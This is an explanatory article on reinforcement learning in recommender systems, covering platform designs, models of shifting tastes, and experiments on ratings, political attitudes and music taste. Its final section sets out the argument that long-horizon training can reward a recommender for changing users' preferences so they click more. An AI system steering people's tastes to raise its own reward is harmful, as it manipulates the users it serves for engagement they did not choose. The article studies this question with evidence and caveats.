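# Preference shaping by reinforcement learning in recommender systems

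## How recommenders learn from the people they serve

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that chooses which videos, posts, songs, news stories, products or other items to show a person from a collection too large to browse. YouTube's home page, Netflix's film suggestions and Spotify's playlists all come from recommenders. Most recommenders learn from records of what people do with the items they are shown. Engineers train the software on these records so that its later choices draw more of the behaviour the engineers want, such as clicks, watch time and return visits. Recordable behaviour of this kind is called engagement.

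People's reactions change a recommender, and what the recommender shows can change the preferences it later serves. This second effect is called preference shaping. Several researchers worry about it most on platforms that use reinforcement learning, a family of training methods that can reward a system for the delayed consequences of its choices. Whether the worry is sound depends on what a given recommender learns from and how far into the future its rewards reach.

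### From catalogue to screen

*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain et al., 2019) describes YouTube's recommender when it had roughly a billion users and a hundred million videos. A large model can't evaluate that many videos while a page loads, so the system works in stages. A fast, rough candidate generator first selects a few hundred videos that suit the user's history and situation. A ranker, which is a larger neural network, then uses data about the user to predict their response to each candidate, including how likely they are to click and how long they would watch. A formula combines these predictions into one score, and the highest-scoring videos go on the page. Some platforms then re-rank the list as a whole, for instance to stop one topic from filling it.

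The scoring formula can be very simple. At Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, use models that predict eight responses to each candidate video, among them watch time, a like, a follow, a comment and a visit to the maker's page. The ranker multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

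$$\text{score}(j) = \sum_{k=1}^{8} w_k \, x_{jk}$$

Here $x_{jk}$ is the predicted response of kind $k$ to video $j$, and $w_k$ is the weight on that kind of response. The system shows the user the six videos with the highest scores. Setting the weights amounts to deciding what the product is for, and people disagree about that. *OneRec Technical Report* (OneRec Team, 2025) mentions hundreds of competing goals within Kuaishou's system, from users, creators and the platform itself.

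The system logs how users respond to the videos it shows, and the log becomes training data for the next version. Almost all of this data measures engagement. Satisfaction is a separate measure of how good people say the service or an item was, and a platform usually has to ask them for it. Industry papers often fail to distinguish the two clearly. For example, in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018) set out to maximise YouTube users' long-term satisfaction, but measure it by clicks and watch time.

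### Three ways to train a recommender

The most common method is supervised learning. Each logged event becomes a training example that records the user, their history, the video they saw and whether they clicked. Training adjusts the model's parameters (the millions or billions of numbers inside it) until its predictions fit the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. In a closely related method, next-item prediction, the model uses the earlier part of a user's history to predict the item that came next. Both methods usually train the model to predict the user's immediate response.

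A contextual bandit treats recommendation as a choice rather than a forecast. The system takes a context, meaning whatever it knows about the user at that moment, picks an item, and observes a reward, such as 1 for a click and 0 for none. It never observes what reward the other items would have produced, so it sometimes has to try items it is uncertain about. As Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, the method assumes that each context is independent of the system's own earlier actions, so it ignores any effect that Monday's videos have on who opens the app on Tuesday.

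Reinforcement learning in its full form drops the assumption. Its standard formal model is the Markov decision process, whose parts are easy to see in the streaming music feed that Matveev and colleagues study:

- The state is what the system knows before it acts. In the music feed it is the listener's history so far.
- The action is the recommender's choice, here the next track.
- The reward is a number that the designers compute from the reaction. A like earns 1, and the fraction of the track that the listener heard adds up to 0.1 more, so each track earns between 0 and 1.1.
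- The transition is the step to the next state, in general a matter of probability. Here the new track and the listener's reaction to it join the history.
- The discount factor, written $\gamma$, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much a later reward counts against an immediate one. Matveev and colleagues set it to 0.9.

A policy is a rule that picks an action (or gives each action a probability) in every state. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy $\pi$ with the largest expected sum of discounted rewards over a run of $T$ steps:

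$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t} r_t\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right]$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a like ten tracks from now counts about a third as much as a like now. With $\gamma = 0$, every term except the first is zero, so training counts only the immediate response to each recommendation. A recommender trained this way is called myopic.

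This difference can change which track a recommender plays. Suppose track A would give a reward of 1.0 now and leave the listener in a state where each of the next five tracks gives 0.2, while track B would give 0.6 now and 0.6 on each of the next five. A myopic recommender plays A. At a discount factor of 0.9, A is worth about 1.7 and B about 2.8, so a recommender that maximises the whole sum plays B. The later rewards may be higher just because B is less tiring, or because it moves the listener's taste towards music that is easier to supply. The case for worrying about reinforcement learning starts from the fact that the recommender gets the same reward either way.

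The recommender's state records only users' behaviour. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she cares about politics, and Bob because his friends were in the cover photos. The recommender may well have the same state for both, although Alice is more likely to read an article about federal politics next. The students' actual interests are not part of the state, but they affect what happens next, and the recommendations may in turn affect those interests.

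A recommender cannot observe the full sum of future rewards when it makes a recommendation, so its training method has to approximate that sum. Chen and colleagues used REINFORCE, an algorithm that adds up the logged rewards that followed a recommendation, over four to ten hours in their case, and raises the probability of making that recommendation in that state in proportion to the total. SlateQ, the method of Ie and colleagues, instead uses an estimate of future value. Its training target for a clicked video is the engagement with that video plus the model's current estimate of the long-term value of what the person would click on the next visit. The longer the time between visits, the more that estimate is discounted.

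### Four kinds of adaptation

"The recommender adapts to its users" can mean four different things, and arguments about preference shaping go wrong when people switch between these meanings. Suppose a user named Ana opens a short-video app every evening on the train and has lately been watching videos about bread.

Personalisation means choosing items using a record of the individual user. *OneRec Technical Report* describes a record at Kuaishou that includes the user's age and gender, the last 20 videos, 256 videos that drew a strong positive reaction, and a compressed history of up to 100,000 videos. If Kuaishou's engineers turned personalisation off, every user would get the same feed, but the other kinds of adaptation could continue. The shared ranking could still change by the minute as reactions came in, and the engineers could still refit the model every night and train it to find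 the one list that brings the most people back the next day.

Live updating means changing the user's record, or the model, as the user responds. If Ana watches two sourdough videos to the end, a system with live updating shows her more of them a few minutes later. Without live updating, the system uses her record as it stood on Sunday. Her feed is still personalized and still includes many bread videos, but nothing she does this week changes it through her record. The model can still get new parameters every night from the whole population's logs, and its training target can still include whether a user returns the next day.

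Retraining means refitting the model on data that its own recommendations produced. To turn it off, engineers fix the parameters on some date and leave them. Ana's record goes on changing with every swipe, because a model needs no new parameters to read a fresh history. YouTube's REINFORCE system ran the two on separate clocks: its picture of the user moved with each video that earned a reward, while the parameters moved with batches of logs that were less than a day old. (Where a platform refits its model within minutes, live updating and retraining shade into each other.)

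Retraining can distort a recommender's choices even without a long planning horizon, because the log holds reactions only to what earlier versions showed. Chen and colleagues simulate ten items with rewards from 1 to 10 and an earlier policy that showed the worst item ten times as often as the best. Training on that log without correction converges on a policy that picks each item in proportion to its reward multiplied by how often the old policy showed it. The best item then gets under 5% of the recommendations, and the two middle items get about 14% each. When they weight each logged event by the ratio of the new policy's probability of that choice to the old policy's, the simulated recommender finds the best item however skewed the log was. The simulated recommendations don't affect the user's state, so the distortion comes entirely from training on reactions to the system's own earlier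 recommendations.

*AIGQ* (2026) reports a ten-day live test of daily updates to a system that suggests search queries on the home page of Taobao, the Chinese shopping site. Click-through was higher with the updates than without them.

A recommender that plans ahead chooses items partly for their effect on later rewards. Without planning, Ana's feed would still keep its personal record, change minute by minute and be refit every night, but its training target would be only her immediate response. With planning, it might include a pottery video that she will probably skip tonight, because people with her history who take up a second hobby open the app more often. Ie and colleagues came close to testing the effect of planning alone. For three weeks, they gave a small fraction of YouTube's users a ranker with the same network design and inputs as the production model, but its scoring used an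 estimate of long-term engagement instead of immediate engagement. Sessions grew longer.

The switches are separate, but some of them have little effect on their own. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that a policy can hardly predict future rewards unless its state includes the user's behaviour, so planning ahead helps most when personalisation is on. Many comparisons also change several switches at once. An experiment that replaces a ranked feed with a chronological one usually turns off all four, so researchers cannot tell from the result which of them mattered.

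### What the platforms run

YouTube has used long-horizon training since at least 2018, when the REINFORCE model was in production there. The model was one of many candidate generators, and a separate ranker still screened its suggestions. The published evidence of SlateQ's use is the three-week test.

Kuaishou's system is probably the clearest deployed case. Cai and colleagues train it to minimise the time between a user's leaving the app and returning, summed over all future sessions. They apply no discount within a session and a factor of 0.95 from one session to the next, so a gap fourteen sessions ahead still counts about half as much as the present one. Because return times arrive hours or days late and depend on much besides the feed, the training also rewards watch time and interactions at every request. Kuaishou launched the system fully. Unusually, the policy sets the eight weights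 in the scoring formula instead of picking videos itself. It does this at each request, based on the user's profile, recent behaviour and the candidate videos. It presumably has less room to steer one person's tastes than a policy that chooses video by video, although raising the weight on follows or comments does change which videos score highest.

Newer uses of reinforcement learning in recommenders are mostly in generative recommenders, which several companies have built since about 2025 and which borrow the design of language models. Each item gets a short string of codes, and the model recommends an item by generating its codes, much as a chatbot generates words. OneRec, the best known, handled about a quarter of requests on Kuaishou's two main apps in 2025. According to *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026), 57% of what users see at Kwai Brazil comes from a generative model's candidates, after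 conventional ranking and re-ranking.

Engineers train generative recommenders first on next-item prediction and then with reinforcement learning against a reward model, a second network that scores how good a recommendation is. *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this procedure on public benchmarks. The recommender proposes a group of items for a given user history, and a frozen teacher model scores each one. Training then makes the items that beat the group's average more probable and the others less so. As in other reinforcement learning, the model takes a sequence of steps, but here each step generates one of the codes that together identify a single item. The sequence ends when the item is fully specified, so training does not take into account what the user does afterward.

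Matveev and colleagues make the same distinction, describing the reinforcement learning in OneRec and OxygenREC, another deployed system, as a way to bring the recommender into agreement with the ranker that supplies its reward, not to optimise long-term reward. A recommender trained this way could still favour longer-term outcomes if the reward model had itself been trained to predict them, for example return visits the following week. Whether a system optimises for the long term therefore depends mostly on what its reward measures and over what period, not on which algorithm it uses. Taobao's query recommender, for example, uses reinforcement learning and gets new parameters every day, but its reward is the click-through rate. Reward models are also imperfect proxies for even immediate behaviour. From two production tests, *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation*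 (2026) concludes that higher reward-model scores alone do not necessarily bring measurable gains in engagement.

Pinterest, by contrast, pursues long-term goals without policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) object that reinforcement learning needs vast amounts of interaction data, must handle an enormous set of possible actions, and depends on rewards that do not carry over from a home feed to a search page. They keep ordinary supervised training but change what the model predicts. One of their targets is a discounted sum of the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow a recommendation later in the session. Pinterest has deployed such targets on its home feed, related items, search and notifications.

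This is a modest form of planning ahead, since an item can rank higher for what tends to follow it. It is looser than Kuaishou's because the sum includes whatever followed the item, whether or not the item caused it, and the engagement target stops at the end of the session. Wang and colleagues chose this target because deep engagement within a session correlates with users returning sooner, a link they describe as observational.

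Training on the immediate response still seems to be the norm. Ie and colleagues said in 2019 that this was true of practical recommenders, and *CALMRec* (Zhan, 2026) says that most deployed rankers learn from immediate labels such as clicks, watch time or purchases. In Pinterest's tests on search, related items and notifications, the control group's rankers predicted only immediate engagement. These sources don't cover every platform, and researchers who introduce a long-horizon method have some reason to describe the rest of the field as short-sighted. Companies also publish what suits them, so the absence of a paper about a method is weak evidence that a platform doesn't use it.

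Much of the recent research on long horizons has also never been tested on real users. Matveev and colleagues evaluated their music recommender on logged data and a model of listeners' feedback. Zhan's long-term results come from simulated users. Xia, Peng and Wang (2026), in *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation*, tested their recommender in a simulator built from Kuaishou data, citing the cost of live trials.

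## What it means to change a preference, and the evidence that recommendations do it

Researchers who write about preference shaping often use the word "preference" loosely. Kasirzadeh and Evans, for example, treat "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" as interchangeable. This does little harm in a model that represents them all with one variable. But experiments with people measure specific responses, such as a click, a star rating or an answer about gun control, and one of these can change without the others changing.

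### Three senses of preference

Ana watches bread videos on the evening train. In the narrowest sense, her preference is a momentary disposition to choose. When she is tired and sees a particular set of six thumbnails, she taps the sourdough video. With a different set, she might well tap something else.

Her taste is more durable. She enjoys baking videos in many situations and would probably still enjoy them next month on another app. What she endorses on reflection may be different. If a friend asked her on Sunday how she would like to spend her commute, she might say she wants to read novels and wishes the app would stop recommending baking videos.

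*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models a user whose momentary choices conflict with their considered interests. The platform can observe how long each session lasts but not the user's utility, which is how much the session benefits them. In one version, more engaging content raises both session length and utility. In another, sessions get longer while utility falls, until the user abruptly quits the platform, which would surprise a company that took long sessions as a sign of contentment.

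The user's preferences need not change at any point in that story. The platform has only found content that appeals to an impulse the user already had. So heavy use that people regret is not, by itself, evidence that a recommender has changed anyone. The stronger evidence would be a change in lasting tastes or opinions, because a recommender can go on serving those after the original menu has gone. (Whether the person would approve of the change is a separate matter.)

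### Four explanations for the same clicks

Bob, one of the two students in Kasirzadeh and Evans's example, clicked on articles about student politics only to see photos of his friends. Suppose that two months later his feed is full of national politics and he clicks on most of it. The recommender may have made him interested in politics, perhaps because he read the articles he had opened for the photos.

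But the recommender may have uncovered an interest in politics that Bob already had. He may never have clicked on it before because no app had shown him much of it. Or he may care no more about politics than he did in the autumn, but have got into the habit of opening the app between lectures and tapping whatever is at the top, whether it is politics or football.

In a fourth process, average behavior changes only because the mix of users changes. Suppose there are 50 students like Alice, who click on 60% of the political articles they see, and 50 like Bob, who click on 20%. The average is 40%. If 30 of the Bobs get bored and delete the app, the average among those who stay rises to 49%, although nobody's taste has changed. A learning system can change its own mix of users by attracting more people who are easy to serve, or by changing the people it has. Krueger and colleagues, whose work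 Kasirzadeh and Evans discuss, count both as auto-induced distributional shift, but only the second is preference shaping.

One could separate the four by giving everyone the same fixed feed for a while afterwards and comparing Bob with similar students whom the recommender had not influenced.

| Process | What has changed | What Bob would do with the common feed |
|---|---|---|
| The system learned an existing taste | The recommender's record of Bob | Click on politics about as often as the comparison students |
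| The taste changed | Bob's liking for politics | Click on politics more often than they do |
| A habit formed | Bob's routine | Open the app more often than they do, whatever it offers |
| Different people stayed | Who is left on the service | Click as he always would have, if he is still there |

Randomised experiments solve only part of this problem. If researchers change the recommendations for a random half of users and track everyone, including those who leave, they can tell that the change caused any difference between the two halves and rule out the possibility that it merely reflects who stayed. To tell whether the recommendations changed the users or changed what the recommender knows about them, researchers must also measure taste somewhere the recommender doesn't control.

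### Models in which tastes move

Most recommenders treat a person's tastes as fixed while estimating them. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, drop that assumption. They represent a person's tastes as a list of numbers $p$, one for each attribute an item might have, such as how funny or how political it is. Each item is a matching list $q$. To get the person's affinity for an item, they multiply the corresponding entries and add up the results, which gives the inner product $p^\top q$. They scale both lists to length 1, so affinity runs from −1 (complete dislike) to 1 (a perfect match). When the person consumes item $q_t$, their tastes move:

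$$\tilde{p}_{t+1} = p_t + \eta_t \,(p_t^\top q_t)\, q_t, \qquad p_{t+1} = \frac{\tilde{p}_{t+1}}{\lVert \tilde{p}_{t+1} \rVert}$$

The step size $\eta_t$ sets how impressionable the person is, and the division on the right restores the list to length 1. The affinity in brackets determines the direction of the change, so the person's tastes move towards an item they like and away from one they dislike. This pattern is called biased assimilation, and Dean and Morgenstern take it from earlier models of how opinions polarise.

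Suppose a recommender repeatedly shows the same item to someone whose affinity for it starts at 0.2, with a step size of 0.1. The affinity rises to 0.47 after ten showings, 0.81 after twenty and 0.96 after thirty. A starting affinity of −0.2 would fall to −0.96 after thirty showings, so repetition strengthens a mild dislike as much as a mild liking.

In this world, a recommender can easily earn high ratings by finding any item the person likes even slightly and repeating it. Its total shortfall from perfect ratings stays below a fixed limit however long it runs. This makes it hard to judge a real recommender by its ratings, because they would rise in much the same way whether the system was getting better at finding what people like or teaching them to like what it shows.

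The model is deliberately simple. It assumes that people consume everything they are shown, never tire of it, and have no tendency to return to their earlier tastes. Dean and Morgenstern also consider a version in which the step size shrinks over time, so that people become more settled. They assume biased assimilation rather than test it.

Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, add a pull in the other direction. Their user has an innate opinion $x_0$ on a scale from −1 to 1. After each click, the new opinion is a weighted average of the innate opinion, the latest opinion and the item $u$ that the user has just consumed:

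$$x_k = \alpha x_0 + \beta x_{k-1} + (1-\alpha-\beta)\,u_{k-1}$$

When the user does not click, the average includes only their innate and latest opinions. Suppose someone firmly against a proposal ($x_0 = -1$) reads article after article in its favour ($u = 1$), with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both at 0.3. Their opinion settles at about 0.14, slightly in favour. If they then stop reading, their opinion moves half of the remaining distance back to −1 at each step, so the recommender has to keep supplying the articles to maintain the change.

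Neither model includes boredom. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) distinguishes two ways repetition might affect a person. Under mere exposure, familiarity alone makes an item more attractive. Under operant conditioning, preferences respond to surprise, the gap between how rewarding the item was and how rewarding the person expected it to be. If a new kind of video turns out better than expected, the person comes to prefer it more. Once they expect it to be good, it no longer surprises them, and both the preference and the engagement fade.

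Samsun Knight, an economist at the University of Toronto, includes over-familiarity in a model of curation in *Engagement-based curation and the evolution of taste*, published in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* in 2026. As Knight explains in *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, economists had mostly assumed that people enjoy an art form more as they experience more of it. In Knight's model, enjoyment follows an inverted U, rising over the first few encounters with an unfamiliar style and falling after too many, as the style becomes stale.

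A curator who sees only engagement therefore has trouble telling whether it reflects the quality of the music or listeners' familiarity with the style. Low engagement with a new genre might only mean that listeners haven't heard enough of it yet. In Knight's example, an algorithm in 1978 tests a few hip-hop tracks on listeners used to disco and funk. Engagement is low, so the algorithm correctly predicts that these listeners won't enjoy hip-hop that month, and it stops promoting the tracks before anyone has had time to acquire the taste.

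Knight considers two curators that go wrong. One understands familiarity perfectly but looks only a short way ahead, so it never invests in a style that takes years to pay off. The other treats engagement as a measure of fixed quality and overlooks how its own past choices helped produce that engagement. Its predictions can become extremely accurate because it keeps creating the conditions under which they hold. Dolan (2026) describes one such trap in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests*. The curator shows a good item until people are sick of it, switches to a poor item just long enough to confirm that it is poor, and never discovers that a rest would have restored the good item's appeal. A moderate amount of random error in the predictions helps the simulated listeners by giving them a break from old favourites and exposing them to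 new styles, but too much error hurts them.

Knight's results come from proofs and from simulations of a thousand runs each, with no human participants. *Discovery Dynamics* (2022) traces the inverted U to psychologist Daniel Berlyne's theory that pleasure peaks between the novel and the familiar. Experimental support for the theory is mixed. *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners* (Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo, 2022) cites studies for and against it, but notes wide agreement that familiarity matters for musical preference.

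The models differ most in what happens after exposure stops. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, tastes stay where the recommender left them. In Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's, they drift back to where they started, and in Knight's, a listener may come to enjoy an overplayed style again. An experiment that measures people only during exposure can't distinguish between these models.

### Displayed predictions and the ratings people give

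Some of the clearest effects come from experiments on ratings. Many services display a prediction of how much the user will like an item, and Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2011), in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, tested whether that number affects the user's own verdict. The journal version appeared in 2013 as *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*

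In one experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known situation comedy and rated it from 1 to 5. The researchers gave some of them a made-up prediction from a recommender system that they would rate it 4.5, and gave others a made-up prediction of 1.5. Among those who saw the prediction before watching, the average rating was 3.48 in the high group and 2.78 in the low group, compared with 3.22 in a control group that saw no prediction. The difference between the high and low groups was 0.71 standard deviations, conventionally a medium-to-large effect.

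The second experiment used a working recommender and 197 new participants. Each watched a show that the system had picked for them, and the researchers displayed the system's real prediction of their rating, that prediction raised or lowered by 1.5 points, or no prediction. Participants shown the raised prediction rated their shows about half a point, or 0.53 standard deviations, higher than those shown the lowered one. Showing the real prediction made no detectable difference compared with showing none. In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes after the predictions had been distorted by varying amounts, and each point of distortion moved their ratings by 0.35 points on average.

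Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that preferences are malleable, but they measured ratings given straight after viewing, and two of their results suggest that the enjoyment itself may not have changed much. The false number shifted ratings just as much when people saw it after the episode, too late to affect how they watched. When the researchers described the recommender as an early test version, the effect shrank to 0.16 standard deviations and was no longer statistically significant. People seem to have used the number as a hint when deciding what to answer. Later laboratory work by the same team fits that interpretation. *Online ratings systems shouldn't just be a numbers game* (2020) reports that the bias was considerably weaker when the display used stars or a thumb without a precise figure.

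None of the three experiments tested whether participants liked comedies any better a week later. The finding still matters for recommenders that learn from ratings, because a user who sees a wrong prediction gives a rating that partly matches it. Training on that rating can reinforce the error even if the user's taste hasn't changed.

### Slanted recommendations, choices and political attitudes

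Changing the recommendations changes what people choose, almost by definition. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports an experiment on 8.5 million Netflix users in which better recommendations raised overall engagement and moved plays from a few superstar titles to a larger number of moderately popular ones. The paper attributes this shift to the better system extracting more precise signals from limited data, and so relying less on overall popularity. If that is right, viewers' tastes were already varied, and the recommender became better at matching them.

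Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured opinions as well as choices in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built a website that looked like YouTube, filled it with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage, and ran four experiments with 8,883 participants in total. In three of the experiments, people answered a survey, came back a week later, watched an opening video and then chose four more, one at a time, from menus of four recommendations. For half the participants, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the last video, while the other half got an even split. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average, and participants took a second survey immediately afterward.

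Compared with balanced menus, slanted menus raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and the share of conservative videos that conservatives chose by 12 points. But if people had picked at random, the slanted menus would still have produced a difference of about 12 points, so the shift in choices gives no reason to think that anyone's preferences changed. Existing preferences did affect choices, since the share of videos participants watched from their own side was 4 to 5 points higher in every group than random picking would have produced.

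Attitudes barely changed. Liu and colleagues scored opinions on the policy from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and their first three experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04. They found statistically significant effects of the slanted menus in only two subgroups, both in the same minimum-wage experiment. Conservatives moved 0.03 to the right, and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05 to the right. A shift of 0.04 on the gun-control index is equivalent to 16% of respondents moving one step on each of its five-point questions.

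Liu and colleagues also randomly assigned moderates to a liberal or a conservative opening video. The assigned video had effects on policy attitudes two or three times as large as the smallest menu effect they could have detected, so the videos could persuade people and the survey could pick up changes in opinion. Tilting the menus that came afterwards had little effect. In the fourth experiment, the researchers removed choice altogether and assigned people to sequences of videos that either grew more extreme or stayed level. This treatment was stronger but less realistic, and it did not produce substantial polarisation either.

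Other researchers have found similar results. Liu and colleagues describe a longer experiment by Haroon and colleagues on more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudges led people to watch more balanced news but had no detectable effect on their attitudes. According to *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025), the field studies around the 2020 US election, some of which removed the personalised feed, found that the choice of algorithm strongly affected what people saw and did but had limited short-run effects on what they thought.

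These null results are fairly strong evidence against the idea that a slanted feed quickly radicalises the average viewer. The main objection is that 23 minutes of exposure is short, although Liu and colleagues reply that typical experiments of this sort expose people to their material for under two minutes and often find effects. The researchers do not claim to rule out slow changes over months, or large effects on a small number of susceptible people.

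A limitation that matters more for reinforcement learning is that the menus in these experiments followed a rule the researchers had fixed in advance. No system was trying different videos on different people and keeping whichever ones worked. A small average effect from a fixed slant therefore doesn't put much of a limit on what a recommender could achieve by searching for the people and items with the largest effects.

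Political opinions may also be unusually hard to change. Most adults have heard about gun control for years, but someone may have no view at all about ambient techno or sourdough.

### Effects that outlast the intervention

Persistence can be a misleading test of lasting taste, as Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) show in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*. In the spring of 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms ran a campaign to get people to go to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short clips telling viewers in a friendly way that it was late. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the clips' ranking score for a random tenth of its users, until each had received one.

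Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from the treated group with 100,000 from the control group. During the campaign week, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the treated group, and total use was 2.18% higher. The increase continued for weeks after the platform stopped boosting the clips.

Luo and colleagues think the clips changed the recommender's estimates of what users liked, rather than giving users a lasting taste for celebrity videos. On their account, the system had underestimated some users' liking for celebrity content and rarely showed it to them, so they had few chances to correct the mistake. The boosted clip gave them one. When they responded to it, the system updated its estimates and kept serving related videos after the campaign. As evidence, Luo and colleagues cite changes in the mix of videos that treated users received, and differences between users who had previously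 seen a lot of celebrity content and those who had seen little.

This explanation is probably right about how the effect began, since a single clip of under thirty seconds is unlikely to create a new taste. The effect is still surprisingly large. About 18% of treated users received a clip, against 2% of the control group, so late-night use must have risen far more than the average among those who saw one because of the boost. The explanation also does not rule out a later change of taste. Luo and colleagues measured time on the app and the make-up of the feed, but did not ask users what they liked. If tastes move as Dean and Morgenstern suppose, several weeks of extra celebrity videos would have strengthened the liking that the recommender had found.

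An effect can last for weeks because the recommender stores data on a person's past behavior and uses it to choose what to show them, even if the person would go straight back to their old choices under a neutral feed. To detect a change in the person, researchers have to measure it outside the feed, after the exposure has ended.

Porcaro and colleagues came close to doing this. They recruited 110 people aged 18 to 42 in Italy, Spain and Portugal who neither knew nor particularly liked electronic music. For the first four weeks, the researchers only recorded what the participants listened to. For the next four weeks, the participants received a mix of electronic music every weekday, 20 in all, with either high or low diversity. Four weeks after the mixes stopped, the participants repeated the questionnaire about electronic music that they had answered at the start.

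Porcaro and colleagues measured attitudes to electronic music through both what participants said about it and their implicit associations with it. They report that diverse recommendations made listeners more open to and curious about the genre and weakened their stereotypes about it. They also say that exposure weakened positive attachments as well as negative ones, which a model where liking simply reinforces itself would not predict. They are cautious about how long the effects last, writing that exposure "may be responsible for long-term impacts".

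Their caution is reasonable. Both groups received electronic music, so the random assignment isolates the effect of diversity. Estimating the effect of hearing the music at all requires comparing participants' answers before and after, and people who are paid to answer questions about a genre week after week might come to like it more, or say they do, for that reason alone. The mixes were also assigned to participants and did not adapt to them. Even so, the study provides more direct evidence of a change in taste than any click log does.

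*A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes another music study, in which nudges such as a default starting playlist led people to explore more widely at first, and some change in their profiles remained afterwards. A profile summarizes what someone plays, so this is evidence about choices. The change could reflect a new taste or an old one that people finally had the chance to act on.

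### The comparison that is missing

These experiments show that displaying predictions changes people's ratings and that altering menus changes their choices. There is weaker evidence that weeks of listening to unfamiliar music can change attitudes. None of the experiments tests whether a recommender trained for long-run reward changes people's preferences more than one trained for the next click.

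Companies have compared the two kinds of training on live users, but they measured engagement rather than preference change. Ie and colleagues' YouTube trial did this, as did the earlier studies that Kasirzadeh and Evans cite in favour of reinforcement learning. Engagement could rise because users' tastes changed, but also because the system knew their existing tastes better or because of habit.

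A proper test would randomly assign users to two recommenders with the same network and inputs, one trained with a discount factor of zero and the other with a high one. After some months, the researchers would move both groups to an identical feed and measure what people choose and what they say they like, including people who had left the service. A large platform could do this with its existing tools, and may have done so without publishing, but outsiders mostly can't. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) says researchers often study these feedback loops in simulation because access to proprietary data is limited, observation periods are short and reproducibility is poor. So the case that planning ahead makes preference shaping worse has come from formal argument and simulated users.

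## Why planning ahead rewards changing people

The best-known version of the formal argument comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. He set it out in a podcast interview with the World Economic Forum soon after his 2021 BBC Reith Lectures. Russell argued that a platform can get more clicks by sending people "a chain of content that turns them into somebody else" than by just sending them things that interest them. The people they become click more readily on whatever the system can send next.

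A recommender can learn to change people without anyone at the company intending it and without the software having any concept of a person. Russell said that, to the algorithm, each user is just a record of what it presented and whether they clicked. Training favors the policy that brings the most clicks in the long run, so if changing people increases clicks, training may produce a policy that changes them. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues likewise argue that long-horizon training gives a recommender a direct incentive to make users' preferences easier to satisfy.

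The argument has four premises:

1. Recommendations alter preferences.
2. Some preferences yield more engagement than others.
3. Training rewards the recommender for engagement that comes later.
4. Training can find the recommendations that exploit all this.

### Two topics and ten recommendations

Suppose a user has a 0.5 chance of clicking on topic A, however often the recommender shows it. The user's chance of clicking on topic B starts at 0.3 and rises by 0.1 each time the recommender shows it, up to 0.8.

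| Showing | Chance of a click on B | Expected clicks so far, showing only A | Expected clicks so far, showing only B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 5.0 | 6.5 |

A myopic recommender with accurate estimates of these chances shows A every time, so the user's taste for B never develops. A recommender that maximises clicks over all ten showings starts with B. It gets 0.3 fewer expected clicks than the myopic one over the first two showings, catches up by the fifth, and finishes 1.5 expected clicks ahead.

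In an endless run, the choice depends on the discount factor $\gamma$. The discounted totals are

$$V_A = \frac{0.5}{1-\gamma}, \qquad V_B = \frac{0.3 + 0.1\,(\gamma+\gamma^2+\gamma^3+\gamma^4+\gamma^5)}{1-\gamma}$$

B is therefore worth more when the five powers of $\gamma$ add up to more than 2, which happens when $\gamma$ is above about 0.71. The music recommender of Matveev and colleagues has a discount factor of 0.9, well above that threshold.

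The result depends on how easily the user's preferences change. If each showing of B added 0.02 instead of 0.1, B would not match A until the 21st showing, and the discount factor would have to exceed about 0.92 for showing B to be worthwhile. A recommender with a factor of 0.9 would then keep showing A. If the user's liking for B could never rise above 0.5, showing A would be better at every discount factor.

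The numbers also don't show what is happening to the user. The recommender would get the same reward whether the user was acquiring a taste for jazz or becoming a bitter partisan. On a real platform, the click rate could rise even if the user's tastes hadn't changed, as Luo and colleagues argued about the bedtime clips.

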